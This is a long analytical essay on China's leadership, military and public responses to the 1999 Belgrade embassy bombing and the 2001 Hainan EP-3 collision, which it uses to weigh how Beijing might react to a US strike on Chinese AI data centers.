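Jiang had particular reasons to worry about crowds that spring. On 25 April about 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, surprised the leaders by gathering outside their compound in Beijing to complain about how officials had treated the movement. The tenth anniversary of the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square fell on 4 June. The embassy bombing came between the two dates, when police action against patriotic students could easily have turned them against the Party.

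Godwin notes that, with the anniversary less than a month away, it was useful to Jiang for students to direct their anger at the United States, so the decision to allow protests looks partly opportunistic. It is difficult to separate this motive from necessity, because the anniversary made it both dangerous to forbid the marches and convenient to permit them. Any estimate of how much the Falun Gong gathering affected the leaders' thinking on 8 May is a guess.

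Zhu Rongji's failed trade mission had also left him and Jiang open to criticism. According to Zong Hairen's book *Zhu Rongji in 1999*, as cited by Godwin, opposition to the trip grew once NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Zhu himself was reluctant to go. Jiang called a Politburo meeting, which approved the visit but agreed to criticize Washington more sharply. So when Clinton turned down the trade offer, the failure reflected on Jiang's judgment as well as Zhu's. After the embassy bombing, people in internet chat rooms called Zhu a traitor.

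Beijing's decision to stop the WTO talks is the best evidence that these pressures affected policy. Jiang and Zhu wanted China to join and had taken a political risk for it, but they now put it off. They may also have hoped for better terms, as some observers suspected at the time. Jiang was away from Beijing when Thomas Pickering came in June to explain the bombing, and Godwin presumes he was avoiding a meeting. But two weeks later Jiang, Zhu and the defense minister each met the departing American ambassador, who took this as a sign that China wanted normal relations again.

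American specialists disagreed at the time about why Beijing was still rejecting the US explanation of the bombing. The US National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) records a meeting of thirteen of them, which the council convened on 30 June. Several attributed the rejection to frustration and arguments among China's leaders. Others saw it as a tactic to calm public anger at home while protecting the useful parts of the relationship with Washington. Even the tactical explanation assumes that the leaders had to respond to public opinion.

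Some of the specialists also warned of "surprise", because frustrated Chinese leaders had in the past adopted hostile policies that seemed to damage their own long-term interests. The leaders did not adopt such a policy in 1999. The WTO talks resumed in the autumn, so public anger and quarrels among the leaders seem to have delayed Jiang's policy by some months without replacing it.

### The general who briefed Jiang

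The army's influence is harder to trace. The fourth part of Swaine's essay series *China's Assertive Behavior* covers the military's role in foreign crises. Swaine warns that little reliable information exists about how senior officers and civilian leaders deal with each other during these crises, and much of what he reports comes from interviews with Chinese scholars and analysts.

Swaine cites interviews by the China specialist Bonnie Glaser indicating that General Xiong Guangkai, who was in charge of military intelligence, personally briefed Jiang and other Politburo members in both crises. In 1999, according to the interviews, he persuaded Jiang that the bombing could not have been an accident and argued for a tough response. If this is accurate, an officer helped to create the belief that best explains why Beijing reacted more harshly in 1999 than in 2001. But Jiang may not have needed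 much persuading, since most of Zhao's students reached the same conclusion on their own.

Other details in Swaine's essay suggest that Xiong mattered more as a trusted adviser than as the army's representative. The Central Military Commission learned of the bombing only after the Politburo Standing Committee had met, because there was no time to convene the commission first. The leaders also asked their foreign affairs advisory group the fairly narrow question of whether Clinton had ordered the bombing. If he hadn't, Jiang could keep dealing with him, even if Jiang believed that someone in the CIA or the Pentagon had chosen the target deliberately.

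### The army's reports from Hainan

In 2001 the leaders depended more on the PLA for information. Mulvenon shows that much of Beijing's public account must have come from military sources, because only the PLA could have supplied details such as the 400 meters between the planes. Official media never mentioned a civilian going to Lingshui to investigate. By the end of the first day, the state news agency was reporting that the American plane had "suddenly veered" into the Chinese one.

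How this account reached the leaders is mostly inference. Mulvenon thinks it probably passed through several levels of command before any civilian saw it, and perhaps went straight from the Central Military Commission to the Standing Committee. Senior officers would have had several chances to embellish it. His suspicion that they misled the civilians rests partly on interviews he conducted that summer, but he admits that the question may be unanswerable.

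The army may instead have been partly mistaken. Godwin points out that the EP-3 turned sharply left just after the collision, so the second Chinese pilot, Zhao Yu, could have thought the turn caused the collision when it resulted from it. The base may also have missed the distress calls because it was listening on a different frequency. Godwin finds no such excuse for the claim that the planes were 400 meters apart.

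The army probably did not have a monopoly on information, either. Admiral Blair later heard that the reports from Hainan conflicted, and Glaser's interviewees said the leaders also received intelligence from the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency. The two ministries and the army's General Staff did not coordinate, and they sometimes refused to share what they knew. The army's version may have prevailed because it came early and from senior officers.

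Mulvenon argues that the leaders could not easily abandon this version once they had adopted it. They would have needed strong evidence to accuse the PLA of lying, and they could get it only by questioning the PLA's story. Jiang probably also wanted the generals' support to stay on as chairman of the Central Military Commission after the Party congress of 2002. The story of an innocent victim suited nationalist opinion, and Bush's public claim that the Chinese pilot was to blame made it even harder for the leaders to back down. Godwin agrees that by the time they may have begun to doubt Zhao Yu's account, it was too late to change their position.

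But Mulvenon overstates the case when he writes that the army's account predetermined the civilians' choices. He thinks it left them unable to offer terms milder than Jiang's four public conditions, yet within a week they had settled for much less. The army's account did determine what Beijing said about the crash, and Beijing never withdrew its claim that the Americans caused it. But the diplomats reached a settlement that did not depend on that claim, because the final letter left the cause open.

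The army may have limited the leaders' options most before the EP-3 crisis began. When Washington protested about dangerous interceptions in December 2000, an American official thought the Foreign Ministry knew little about them. It suggested that the pilots or their units were acting on their own, according to a press report that Godwin cites. If so, a few naval aviators created a dispute that the country's leaders then had to settle.

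### Civilian and military newspapers compared

Mulvenon also looked for signs of a split in public statements. He compared the demands and tone of relevant articles from *People's Daily*, the army newspaper *Liberation Army Daily* and the state news agency, and of transcripts of the Foreign Ministry's daily briefings. His study shows what each side was willing to print but not how often, because he did not count phrases or score articles.

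| April 2001 | Civilian leaders and media | Military leaders and media |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | *People's Daily* welcomes the withdrawal of three American destroyers. | The defense minister, Chi Haotian, accuses Washington of a "Cold War mentality". |
| 5 April | The Foreign Ministry calls American regret "a step in the right direction". | *Liberation Army Daily* repeats Jiang's four conditions and says that Chinese soldiers "cannot be intimidated". |
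| 7–9 April | *People's Daily* borrows the army's language and attacks "the ugly face of hegemonism". | Chi warns Washington not to evade responsibility, but General Zhang Wannian says diplomacy will resolve the dispute. |
| 11–12 April | A *People's Daily* commentary says most Americans favor friendship with China. | *Liberation Army Daily* says the army trusts the leadership "more than ever". |

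Civilian officials and the military made the same demands throughout, and from 6 April the army repeatedly declared its loyalty to Jiang by name. But the two differed in tone. Civilian officials mixed their criticism with friendly remarks about the United States, while military leaders and newspapers made almost none, even after the settlement.

Mulvenon considers two explanations for this: a real disagreement, or a deliberate arrangement in which the army played the harsher role. He finds the second too clever but says the evidence is too fragmentary to prove the first. A simpler possibility is that the editors of *Liberation Army Daily*, writing mainly for soldiers, had little reason to praise the country whose plane those soldiers blamed for the death of one of their pilots. The private interviews are better evidence of disagreement. Some officers reportedly saw the settlement as weakness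 by civilian leaders, and Rumsfeld's combative press conference after the crew's release probably strengthened that opinion.

### What the army and the public did not get

No source shows the PLA overruling the civilian leaders in either crisis. Godwin calls the military's part in the diplomacy "completely opaque". He thinks its commanders must have had a say, but notes that they took no visible part in either set of negotiations. The officers who complained about the 2001 settlement had evidently failed to prevent it. When American surveillance flights resumed in May, Chinese pilots intercepted them more carefully than before, which suggests someone in Beijing had told them to.

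Public pressure did not force the leaders to act in 2001 either. Police guarded the American embassy closely and detained the few protesters who came. Gries could reply that repression still hurt the leaders politically, and that they made up for it by holding the crew and demanding an apology. This claim is almost impossible to test. If leaders act tough because they expect public anger, people may never need to protest, and there would be no visible evidence that public opinion had influenced the decision. Leaders who wanted an apology for their own reasons would have behaved in much the same way.

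The record supports a limited version of this view. Public anger probably made the leaders take a harder public line in 1999 and slowed their return to normal relations. In 2001 the army's reports largely determined whom Beijing blamed. The leaders still reached a settlement in both crises, but the crises did little to test whether they could resist a demand for force.

### After an attack that killed people in China

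Gries, Mulvenon and Godwin did not write about attacks on computing sites, so what follows extrapolates from their arguments. This view implies that if American missiles hit a data center in China and killed its staff, the public would want visible retaliation, and an apology would help the leaders much less than it did in 1999. Godwin says Beijing's strategy of drawing out negotiations depended on favorable conditions. In 1999 Washington admitted its mistake at once, and in 2001 China held an American crew. Chinese leaders would have neither advantage after a deliberate strike.

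China's leaders could still keep people off the streets. For Weiss, a ban on protests would be reassuring, but Gries's argument suggests that leaders who silenced patriots after such an attack might have to compensate with tougher action abroad. The first days would be the most dangerous. Zhao's findings give some hope that anger would fade, but he says this depends on such incidents being rare and the two countries not being at war. A second strike would violate the first condition and perhaps the second.

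The army would also have much more influence than it had after the collision. Its radar operators and air-defense units would probably provide the first account of the attack, and a mistake in that account about who was responsible or how many had died could be hard to correct once the government had repeated it in public. After a strike on Chinese territory, officers might also have plans ready, while diplomats might have nothing equally quick to offer. Swaine reports that in 1995–96 the leaders accepted an existing army plan for exercises and missile firings near Taiwan and reportedly never reexamined it as the crisis developed.

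American precautions could make matters worse. Swaine cites research by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston suggesting that Chinese officials tend not to use military moves to reinforce diplomatic messages early in a crisis, whereas Washington often does. Chinese officials might therefore see an American carrier heading to the region as preparation for a larger attack and overreact. Meanwhile, American officials might hear nothing from Beijing for a day or more because Chinese leaders were still trying to reconcile conflicting reports.

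China's harsh opening response did limited harm in 1999 and 2001 because it consisted of demands and canceled meetings. After a deadly strike on its AI infrastructure, the opening response might include missile attacks, which later negotiations could not undo.

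## The view that Beijing's real answer came later, in weapons

By the end of 1999 Beijing had settled the embassy claims and reached a trade agreement with Washington. The diplomatic consequences for the United States were $32.5 million in settlement payments and some months of canceled meetings. Some scholars of the Chinese military describe a second response, which began at about the same time but took years to become visible. By their account, Chinese leaders concluded in May 1999 that they had no good way to punish the United States for such an attack, and they ordered the PLA to find one.

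Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the fullest version of this view. *Strategic Substitution* (Cunningham 2022) argues that the bombing led China to turn to cyberattacks and similar weapons to pressure the United States. Her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) develops the argument. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said she had analyzed hundreds of Chinese-language sources, including PLA research and biographies of senior officials, and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts.

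### The leverage that China lacked

Cunningham defines leverage as the ability to harm an adversary in ways that influence its decisions. A country has a "leverage deficit" when its leaders learn from a crisis that their existing forces are inadequate. With those forces, they would have to make humiliating concessions in the next dispute or fight a war they would probably lose.

Nuclear weapons do not automatically solve this problem, because a government that wants to coerce a nuclear-armed rival has to threaten something serious without setting off a nuclear war. Some states rely on conventional forces strong enough to win outright, as the United States did after the Cold War. Others, such as Pakistan and Russia, threaten to use nuclear weapons first. In 1999 China was too weak to rely on conventional forces, and its leaders doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons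 first.

Cunningham calls China's solution "strategic substitution". China would threaten to escalate a conventional war with non-nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear weapons for retaliation against a nuclear attack. If China then disabled American satellites or power grids, the United States would have to decide whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, an interview with a journal on Chinese politics, Cunningham gives three criteria for weapons that suit this purpose. They must threaten large-scale damage that is hard to defend against, and using them must cross a recognized threshold in a limited war. They must also share technology with nuclear forces, so that using them could accidentally lead to nuclear escalation. She thinks precise conventional missiles, offensive cyber operations and counter-space weapons (those that attack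 or jam satellites) meet all three.

### Orders after the bombing

Cunningham reports that Jiang Zemin treated the bombing as proof that China had too little leverage and told the PLA to look urgently for a remedy. Zhang Wannian, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, passed on the order. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, warned that the army had to learn to "win from a position of inferiority". Small groups of officers then studied the Kosovo war and drew up recommendations, which eventually reached Jiang for approval.

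Jiang apparently had no firm idea which weapons he wanted. He set the aim, the PLA decided which options he would see, and he later approved the response. The PLA therefore had much more influence over the weapons than it visibly had over the talks with Washington.

The aim was also broader than preventing another bombing like the one in Belgrade. Cunningham told the podcast ChinaTalk that Jiang wanted capabilities that would make future conflicts, particularly one over Taiwan, too dangerous for the United States to join. If the embassy bombing was a targeting error, as Washington said, no Chinese weapon would have deterred it, because nobody had decided to attack China. The search for leverage made sense mainly to leaders who believed the bombing was deliberate.

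In *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, Cheung (2023) told a US congressional commission that China also established the 995 Project Leading Small Group in response to the bombing. The group oversees the development of major weapons, especially those meant for strategic deterrence. Its name apparently stands for May 1999, just as the 863 Program, a state research effort, was named for March 1986. Fisher writes in *The PLA's High-Tech Future* that China launched the 863 Program in response to Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defense.

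The 995 program has its own five-year plans, and its research money comes from outside the official defense budget. In 2023, 24 years after the bombing, Cheung still listed the heads of its leading group among the most influential officials in Chinese weapons development. This is strong evidence that the bombing had a lasting institutional effect, but weaker evidence about particular weapons, because "strategic deterrence" could cover both nuclear and non-nuclear ones.

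The accounts of who gave which order deserve more caution, since biographers of Chinese generals have reason to present their subjects as decisive. Fisher's contemporary report of "an apparent crash program" to build weapons for a conflict over Taiwan is even weaker evidence, because he relied partly on rumors in the Hong Kong press.

### Missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons

China did not choose all three kinds of weapon at once. The table follows Cunningham's dating of the decisions to use them for leverage.

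| Weapon | Decision | Crisis behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional missiles | December 1995 | Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | A larger, more accurate force able to reach Taiwan and American forces in the region |
| Offensive cyber operations | After May 1999 | Embassy bombing | Rapid but uncoordinated growth, then tighter control from about 2014 |
| Counter-space weapons | Probably between late 2000 and late 2002 | Embassy bombing | A laser dazzled an American satellite around 2005; a missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite in 2007 |

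China had the missiles partly by luck, because its arms industry had developed short-range ones to sell in the Middle East and the United States pressed Beijing not to export them. The Second Artillery, which then operated only nuclear missiles, wanted a role in smaller wars and proposed to use them with conventional warheads. China fired some near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and its leaders decided that a bigger force could discourage both Taiwanese independence and American intervention. After the embassy bombing, they concluded that this plan was no longer enough.

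Cyberattacks looked like a quick and cheap addition to China's arsenal. PLA officers studying Kosovo noticed that Serbian militias had defaced NATO web pages. The attacks did trivial damage but showed how easily a weaker side could cause trouble for an advanced opponent. China also had few computer networks to lose. According to ChinaTalk, officers had known about "computer virus weapons" since the Gulf War of 1991, but the PLA did not actively pursue them until after May 1999.

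China then pursued these weapons in a hurry. Many parts of the PLA started their own cyber operations, and their commanders had considerable freedom to act without approval from the top. By about 2010 China depended on networks too, and its leaders worried about retaliation for attacks they had not authorized. The PLA revised its doctrine between 2012 and 2014 and put its cyber units under a new force at the end of 2015.

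Anti-satellite weapons took longer. Chinese writers argued that threats against satellites were more credible than nuclear threats because they were flexible, concerned military targets and would not directly kill anyone if carried out. But China wanted military satellites of its own, so from the start it planned to keep any fighting in space limited. Cunningham infers the date of the decision from Jiang's speeches, so she can only narrow it to a period of about two years.

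### Air defense and the military budget

In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* (2024), the retired PLA colonel Yue Gang says that China made a full upgrade of its air defenses a priority after the bombing. He lists early-warning satellites, a surveillance network, defenses against cruise missiles, radar to detect stealth aircraft and better surface-to-air missiles. He adds that the PLA was impressed that American bombs had cut through several floors of the embassy to reach the basement.

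Yue was speaking 25 years later and gave no dates for these projects. They would also have done more to protect Chinese territory than to protect an embassy abroad, so they look like a response to the whole air campaign. Ni Lexiong, a Shanghai military commentator quoted in the same article, says the Gulf War and then NATO's success in subduing a country from the air alone led China to modernize its forces earlier and faster.

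The article also reports that China's defense budget grew by double-digit percentages for more than a decade from 1999, after falling to 1.03 percent of GDP in 1997. This does not show that the bombing caused the increase, because China's legislature approves the budget each March and had already passed the 1999 budget when the bombs fell. The published figures also do not show how much went to the 995 program.

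### The debate over peace and development

Since the 1980s Chinese leaders had justified low military spending with Deng Xiaoping's judgment that "peace and development" were the main trends in the world. If a major war was unlikely, China could put its economy first. NATO's intervention in Kosovo made that judgment harder to defend, because some Chinese saw the air campaign as a possible rehearsal for intervention in China. The embassy bombing intensified the dispute, which *China Reconsiders Its National Security* (Finkelstein, 2000) calls "the great peace and development debate of 1999".

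Beijing had to decide whether to move money and attention from the economy to the armed forces. According to a report by the US Department of Defense (2000), some Chinese officials seriously considered giving defense a higher place among national priorities. The senior leaders decided against this in August 1999, at their annual summer retreat in Beidaihe, and reaffirmed the priority of economic growth. Jiang had already signaled as much in a speech on developing western China, which is included in the *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin*. He gave it on 17 June, a day after Thomas Pickering was in Beijing to present the American explanation of the bombing.

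The outcome at Beidaihe helps explain which weapons Beijing chose, though it may seem to contradict the claim that Beijing answered with weapons. China was not going to spend enough to match the American armed forces, and doing so would have taken decades anyway. Zhang Wannian warned the PLA that its money was limited and its conventional forces were weak. Computer attacks and a small number of specialized weapons could give China some leverage within a few years, at a price its leaders would accept.

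It also suggests that the diplomacy was not a trick to buy time for rearmament. Jiang wanted trade with the United States and a means of threatening it, and he could pursue both.

### The debate over using nuclear weapons first

When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one. The policy goes back to Mao, and the armed forces must follow it and cannot change it. In her UCLA Burkle Center talk, Cunningham said that Chinese experts had reopened the question of nuclear policy during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and the crisis of 1999.

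An intense debate followed in the early 2000s over whether to attach conditions to the promise. Cunningham found evidence of it in leaked teaching materials from the missile force, which discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear use and sending nuclear warnings to an enemy, but not what the force would do if the enemy ignored the warnings. One officer tried to fill that gap in a dissertation that considered exploding a nuclear weapon in space if a war over Taiwan was going badly.

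China kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, without adding conditions. One reason was doubt that threatening first use would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. Zhu Guangya, a scientist who had overseen China's nuclear weapons design, held this view. Another reason was the top leaders' attachment to Mao's policy. China had meanwhile found non-nuclear alternatives, including a way to attack satellites without a nuclear explosion.

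China has expanded its nuclear arsenal much faster since 2019, but Cunningham has found little evidence that it is adopting first use. The debate still matters for an attack on Chinese soil because officers were willing to question the long-standing no-first-use policy after three deaths at an embassy, though they did not persuade China's leaders to change it.

### What the bombing started

Much of what China built after 1999 had earlier origins. The Gulf War showed Chinese officers how far behind they were, and in January 1993 Jiang presented a new military strategy for local wars fought with high technology. In September 1999, four months after the embassy bombing, the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute published a study by the analyst Mark Stokes (not the Jacob Stokes of the CNAS report). He described a focused program of strategic modernization that had been under way for much of the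 decade, and so had begun well before the bombing.

The Taiwan Strait crisis led to the missile decision and probably influenced other weapons programs. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* traces some of the motives for China's aircraft carriers and "carrier killer" missiles to that crisis. The term *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", which refers to weapons that a weaker side could use against a stronger one, also became noticeable in Chinese military texts before the bombing. Bruzdzinski finds it in materials from 1995 and more often by 1999.

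The Kosovo air campaign is harder to separate from the embassy bombing, because the bombing happened during the campaign. Chinese officers would have studied the campaign even if NATO had not hit the embassy. The web attacks that interested them were directed at NATO and had nothing to do with the Chinese deaths. The bombing probably added urgency and an order from China's leadership.

Offensive cyber operations are the best evidence for that effect. The PLA had known about the technology for eight years without seriously pursuing it but began to soon after the bombing, so availability cannot explain the timing. Counter-space weapons are weaker evidence, because officers had begun to consider them in the late 1990s, after the Taiwan crisis, and the decision came at least a year after the bombing.

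A weapon that China acquired after 1999 was not necessarily a response to Belgrade. To avoid assuming that it was, Cunningham starts each case years before the crisis and compares the weapons China chose with similar ones it could have used for leverage but did not. Her doctoral thesis, *Maximizing leverage* (2018), examines seven decisions on missile, cyber and space forces going back to 1988. This method makes her argument much stronger than a list of purchases would, although it still rests on two crises.

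Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the Pentagon under President Biden, doubts that any single crisis mattered so much. He told ChinaTalk that without the Taiwan crisis or the Hainan collision, something else would probably have had a similar effect, because China was growing richer and the United States kept demonstrating its military superiority. Cunningham agrees that China would have modernized anyway, but thinks it might have done so without investing in these means of coercion. The two positions are fairly close. China would almost certainly have become stronger militarily, and the bombing mainly affected how soon it sought particular weapons and what it wanted them for.

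### Whether the Hainan collision had a similar effect

Cunningham discusses the EP-3 incident in her book, but in her UCLA Burkle Center talk she named only the Taiwan crisis and the embassy bombing as leverage deficits. No comparable order from Jiang or new weapons program is known to have followed the collision.

Her theory offers a plausible reason. China had leverage while it held the American crew and plane. The PLA also learned little from the collision, since the surveillance flights were an old practice.

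The EP-3 collision happened during the period when Jiang probably approved counter-space weapons, and at around the same time as the nuclear debate, so it could have strengthened the case for decisions already in progress. But it cannot have started the search for leverage, which had begun two years earlier.

### After an attack on AI sites

Cunningham writes about AI as a military technology, not about attacks on the places where companies build it. If her argument applies to such an attack, China's behavior in the first month would be a poor guide to what it did over the next ten years. Beijing might protest, cancel meetings and agree to a settlement while its leaders ordered the PLA to make sure that nobody could carry out such an attack again. American officials could easily mistake the public response for acceptance.

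They might have to wait years to learn otherwise. Almost eight years passed between the embassy bombing and China's destruction of a satellite in 2007, and Cunningham's article on the decisions behind it appeared 15 years later. A sudden increase in the defense budget would be an unreliable sign, because the money for a new program might never appear there. The creation of a high-level group like the one for the 995 program would be a better sign, if outsiders found out about it.

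China's long-term response would depend on the weakness the attack exposed. If missiles had reached a data center easily, China's leaders would want better air defenses and might scatter or bury their computing sites. If they had found no way to respond short of a major war, they would look for one, and the obvious choice would be a way to threaten American data centers. Drones might serve that purpose. Cunningham expects China to use them mainly for ordinary fighting unless it faces a new leverage deficit, which such an attack could create.

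Acquiring weapons in a hurry could itself be dangerous. After 1999 the PLA's cyber units grew fastest in the years when the leadership had least control over them, and it took about fifteen years to correct this. A similar rush after an attack on AI sites might give powerful new tools to officers whom Beijing did not closely supervise.

This is a problem for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory of mutual sabotage. Even if China gave up the damaged project, it might spend the following years making the next act of sabotage much more dangerous for the United States. The threat their theory depends on would then become less credible each time Washington carried it out. Some of China's new weapons might also make the standoff more stable by deterring attacks, but only after a period in which neither government was sure what the other could do.

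However, the delay in 1999 was partly involuntary. Jiang ordered a search for leverage because he had so little. A government that already has such weapons could use them in the first month.

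## The view that accidents abroad say little about a deliberate attack at home

A skeptic would argue that China's leaders would see an attack on a data center as a different kind of event from the Belgrade bombing and the Hainan collision, rather than a worse version of them. Washington described both incidents as accidents, both took place outside China, and neither destroyed anything that China's power depended on. If Beijing settled for those reasons, its conduct in 1999 and 2001 is a poor basis for forecasting its response to a deliberate attack at home on infrastructure that its power does depend on.

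### Five differences

The skeptic can point to five differences, which apply unevenly to the two cases:

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Hainan, 2001 | Deliberate strike on a Chinese AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Washington denied it, but many Chinese officials did not believe the denial. | Washington denied it. China's leaders apparently agreed in private, while publicly blaming the American pilot. | An American president would have ordered it. |
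| Location | An embassy in a European war zone | Over the sea about 104 kilometers from Hainan, then a Chinese airfield | The Chinese mainland |
| Casualties | Three dead, more than 20 injured | One dead | Anywhere from none to dozens |
| Value of the target | Great as a symbol, small as a source of power | One fighter and its pilot | Very high, if leaders expect AI to decide economic and military strength |
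| Further attacks | NATO kept bombing Yugoslavia, but nobody threatened to hit China again. | Surveillance flights would resume and might cause another collision. | Likely, because China could rebuild |

Casualties are the weakest of these differences, because missiles that hit a nearly empty computing hall at night might kill fewer people than the bombs in Belgrade did. Location matters more, even though Beijing called the embassy bombing a violation of its sovereignty. The embassy stood on Yugoslav land, and the treaty that protected it did not make that land Chinese territory. The bombing also did not show that American weapons could get through China's defenses to its cities.

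The expectation of more attacks may matter most. Anyone who bombed a data center to stop China from building a powerful AI system would have to consider bombing its replacement. Chinese leaders would know this, so after an apology and a payment they still would not know whether the next site was safe.

### What Chinese leaders and experts believed in 1999

The distinction between an accident and a deliberate attack is less clear for the embassy bombing, because it relies on the American account that the bombing was an accident. Many Chinese officials and experts thought the United States had hit the embassy on purpose, and Beijing still settled the dispute.

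According to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, Jiang Zemin told the emergency Politburo meeting he feared that China would have been attacked sooner without the nuclear weapons and satellites it had built under Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai. If he said this, he was already describing the bombing as an attack. But the remark comes from a closed meeting, and it was politically useful to Jiang, whose critics thought him soft on Washington. Bonnie Glaser heard in interviews that General Xiong Guangkai had convinced Jiang the bombing was no accident. This is more direct evidence of Jiang's private belief, though it is also secondhand.

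A 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts found that 16 thought the bombing was intentional, but 14 of those 16 did not suspect President Clinton of involvement. The sample is too small to show how common the belief that the bombing was intentional was among Chinese officials. The near agreement about Clinton is more useful because it matches other evidence. Li Daoyu, a former Chinese ambassador, said that "we don't say it was a decision of Clinton or the White House", and in May 1999 China's leaders had asked their foreign affairs advisers about this possibility.

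The Beijing students Zhao surveyed similarly separated the bombing from the wider relationship. Most thought the attack was deliberate, but most did not believe that the United States had treated China as an enemy state.

Evidence could not have changed some of this disbelief. Before Thomas Pickering arrived to explain the bombing, Zhang Zhongyun, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, predicted that his account would not satisfy China. In the South China Morning Post's *Bombing account 'will not be truth'*, Zhang reasoned that if the bombing was intentional, Washington would hide the truth and invent an excuse, and if it was a mistake, Washington should punish whoever was responsible. Like many of Zhao's students, he assumed that the American government was competent. By contrast, the China specialist Michael Yahuda told RFE/RL that he preferred the "cock-up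 theory of history", in which governments and bureaucracies always get things wrong.

In October 1999 two European newspapers, *The Observer* and *Politiken*, reported a possible motive for a deliberate attack. Relying largely on anonymous sources, they said NATO believed the embassy was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army and had moved it from a list of prohibited targets to a list of approved ones. War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* calls *The Observer*'s version the most controversial of the investigations into the bombing. American and British officials called the story a fabrication, and a *New York Times* investigation in April 2000 found no evidence of a deliberate attack. Zhao had finished surveying students before the story appeared, so it cannot explain what they believed. But Beijing signed the agreement on the embassy building that December, two months after the story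 appeared, so even a published allegation of intent did not prevent a settlement.

If true, a 2011 report in *The Sunday Times* would help explain why Jiang settled. It described an unpublished memoir in which he supposedly wrote that China had let Serbian forces use the embassy and that American officials had privately shown Beijing the evidence. Jiang would then have had good reason both to think the bombing was deliberate and to avoid a long public argument about it. But one newspaper's account of an unpublished memoir is weak evidence, and Pan Zhanlin, China's ambassador in Belgrade at the time, denied that Yugoslav forces had used the building for their broadcasts.

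The suspicion lasted, at least in the army. In 2011, after a NATO attack in Pakistan, the Chinese general Ma Xiaotian asked American officials, "Were you using the wrong maps again?"

### Why Beijing could settle anyway

The US claim that the bombing was an accident was useful even to people who thought it was a lie. It let Clinton apologize within days without giving up a policy or admitting to an act of war. It also let Jiang accept the apology without agreeing with Clinton about what had happened inside the CIA, since, as far as Jiang knew, Clinton had not ordered the attack.

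The belief that someone below Clinton had chosen the target also fits Beijing's repeated demand for punishment. China could demand punishment whether the culprits were plotters or merely careless, and doing so directed attention away from the president. According to Wikipedia, the Chinese government later ordered the media to stop criticizing him. *China's predicament*, a Christian Science Monitor commentary from the time, noted that Beijing demanded investigations as though it did not believe the bombing was an accident, but postponed meetings without canceling them and kept consulting Washington about North Korea.

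The skeptic therefore has to define the difference more narrowly. In 1999 China's leaders probably thought the embassy bombing was deliberate, but the American president denied that it was, and they did not need to blame him personally. Neither condition would hold if a president openly ordered a strike on a data center. He could not blame a subordinate, and he could not apologize without disowning his own decision. A covert attack that Washington denied might partly restore both conditions. The Hainan collision does not test this argument, because Chinese leaders concluded early on that it was an accident.

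Research on how leaders make decisions suggests that an admission of intent could change the outcome completely. James and Zhang's *Chinese Choices* examines nine Chinese crises between 1950 and 1996 using a model in which leaders choose in two stages. They first discard any option that would hurt them too much politically, however good it looks on economic, diplomatic or military grounds. They then choose among the remaining options, either by weighing all costs and benefits or by picking the one that does best on what matters most to them.

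James and Zhang find that the nine crises they studied generally fit the model. Those crises do not include 1999 or 2001, but the model is easy to apply to both. In 1999 Jiang could accept an apology for an accident and survive politically, so that option reached the second stage, where trade with the United States counted heavily in its favor. After an openly ordered strike, settling for an apology might fail at the first stage. Trade would then make no difference, however valuable, because the leaders would have rejected the option before weighing its economic benefits.

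### When China has used force

China has been more willing to fight near its own borders than it was over the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. The People's Republic was a year old and had no nuclear weapons when it went to war with the United States in Korea. In early October 1950, Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North and South Korea. Most American officials who saw the message thought it was a bluff. American troops crossed the line within days, and Chinese forces attacked before the end of the month.

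Three later conflicts were also close to home:

| Conflict | What China's leaders wanted to stop | Warning beforehand | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | An American-led advance toward the Chinese border | A private message through India, along with public statements | Entered the war and fought until 1953 |
| India, 1962 | Indian military posts in disputed border areas | Months of protests | Attacked, paused, attacked again, then declared a ceasefire |
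| Soviet Union, 1969 | Soviet pressure along the border | None that Moscow recognized | Ambushed a Soviet patrol |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia and its alliance with Moscow | Public threats to teach Vietnam a lesson | Invaded, then withdrew after about a month |

China also shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958. In all these cases it acted before any opponent had attacked the Chinese interior. An American missile strike on a data center there would go further than any provocation that led Chinese leaders to fight, which supports the skeptic's argument about location. But those leaders were mostly trying to stop a neighbor, or an army approaching the border, and they could send large forces to meet it. After a missile strike from far away, China's leaders would have to find a target elsewhere, perhaps American bases in Asia.

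Beijing usually warned its opponents what it would not accept, but it sometimes passed the message through a third country, and in 1950 the recipients did not believe it. These warnings also gave India and the United States weeks or months to change course. A preventive strike would probably rely on surprise, so China might have no chance to issue a warning before it had to decide how to respond.

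Chinese leaders have, however, told other governments in advance how they would respond to bombing of China itself. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, Gerson (2010) describes a message from 1965, when the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam. Zhou Enlai told Pakistan's foreign minister, hoping he would pass it on to Washington, that extensive American bombing of China would be war, "and a war has no boundaries". China might respond to an air campaign by fighting on the ground wherever it chose. The United States never carried out such a campaign, so nobody knows whether he meant it.

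### The Soviet threat to China's nuclear sites

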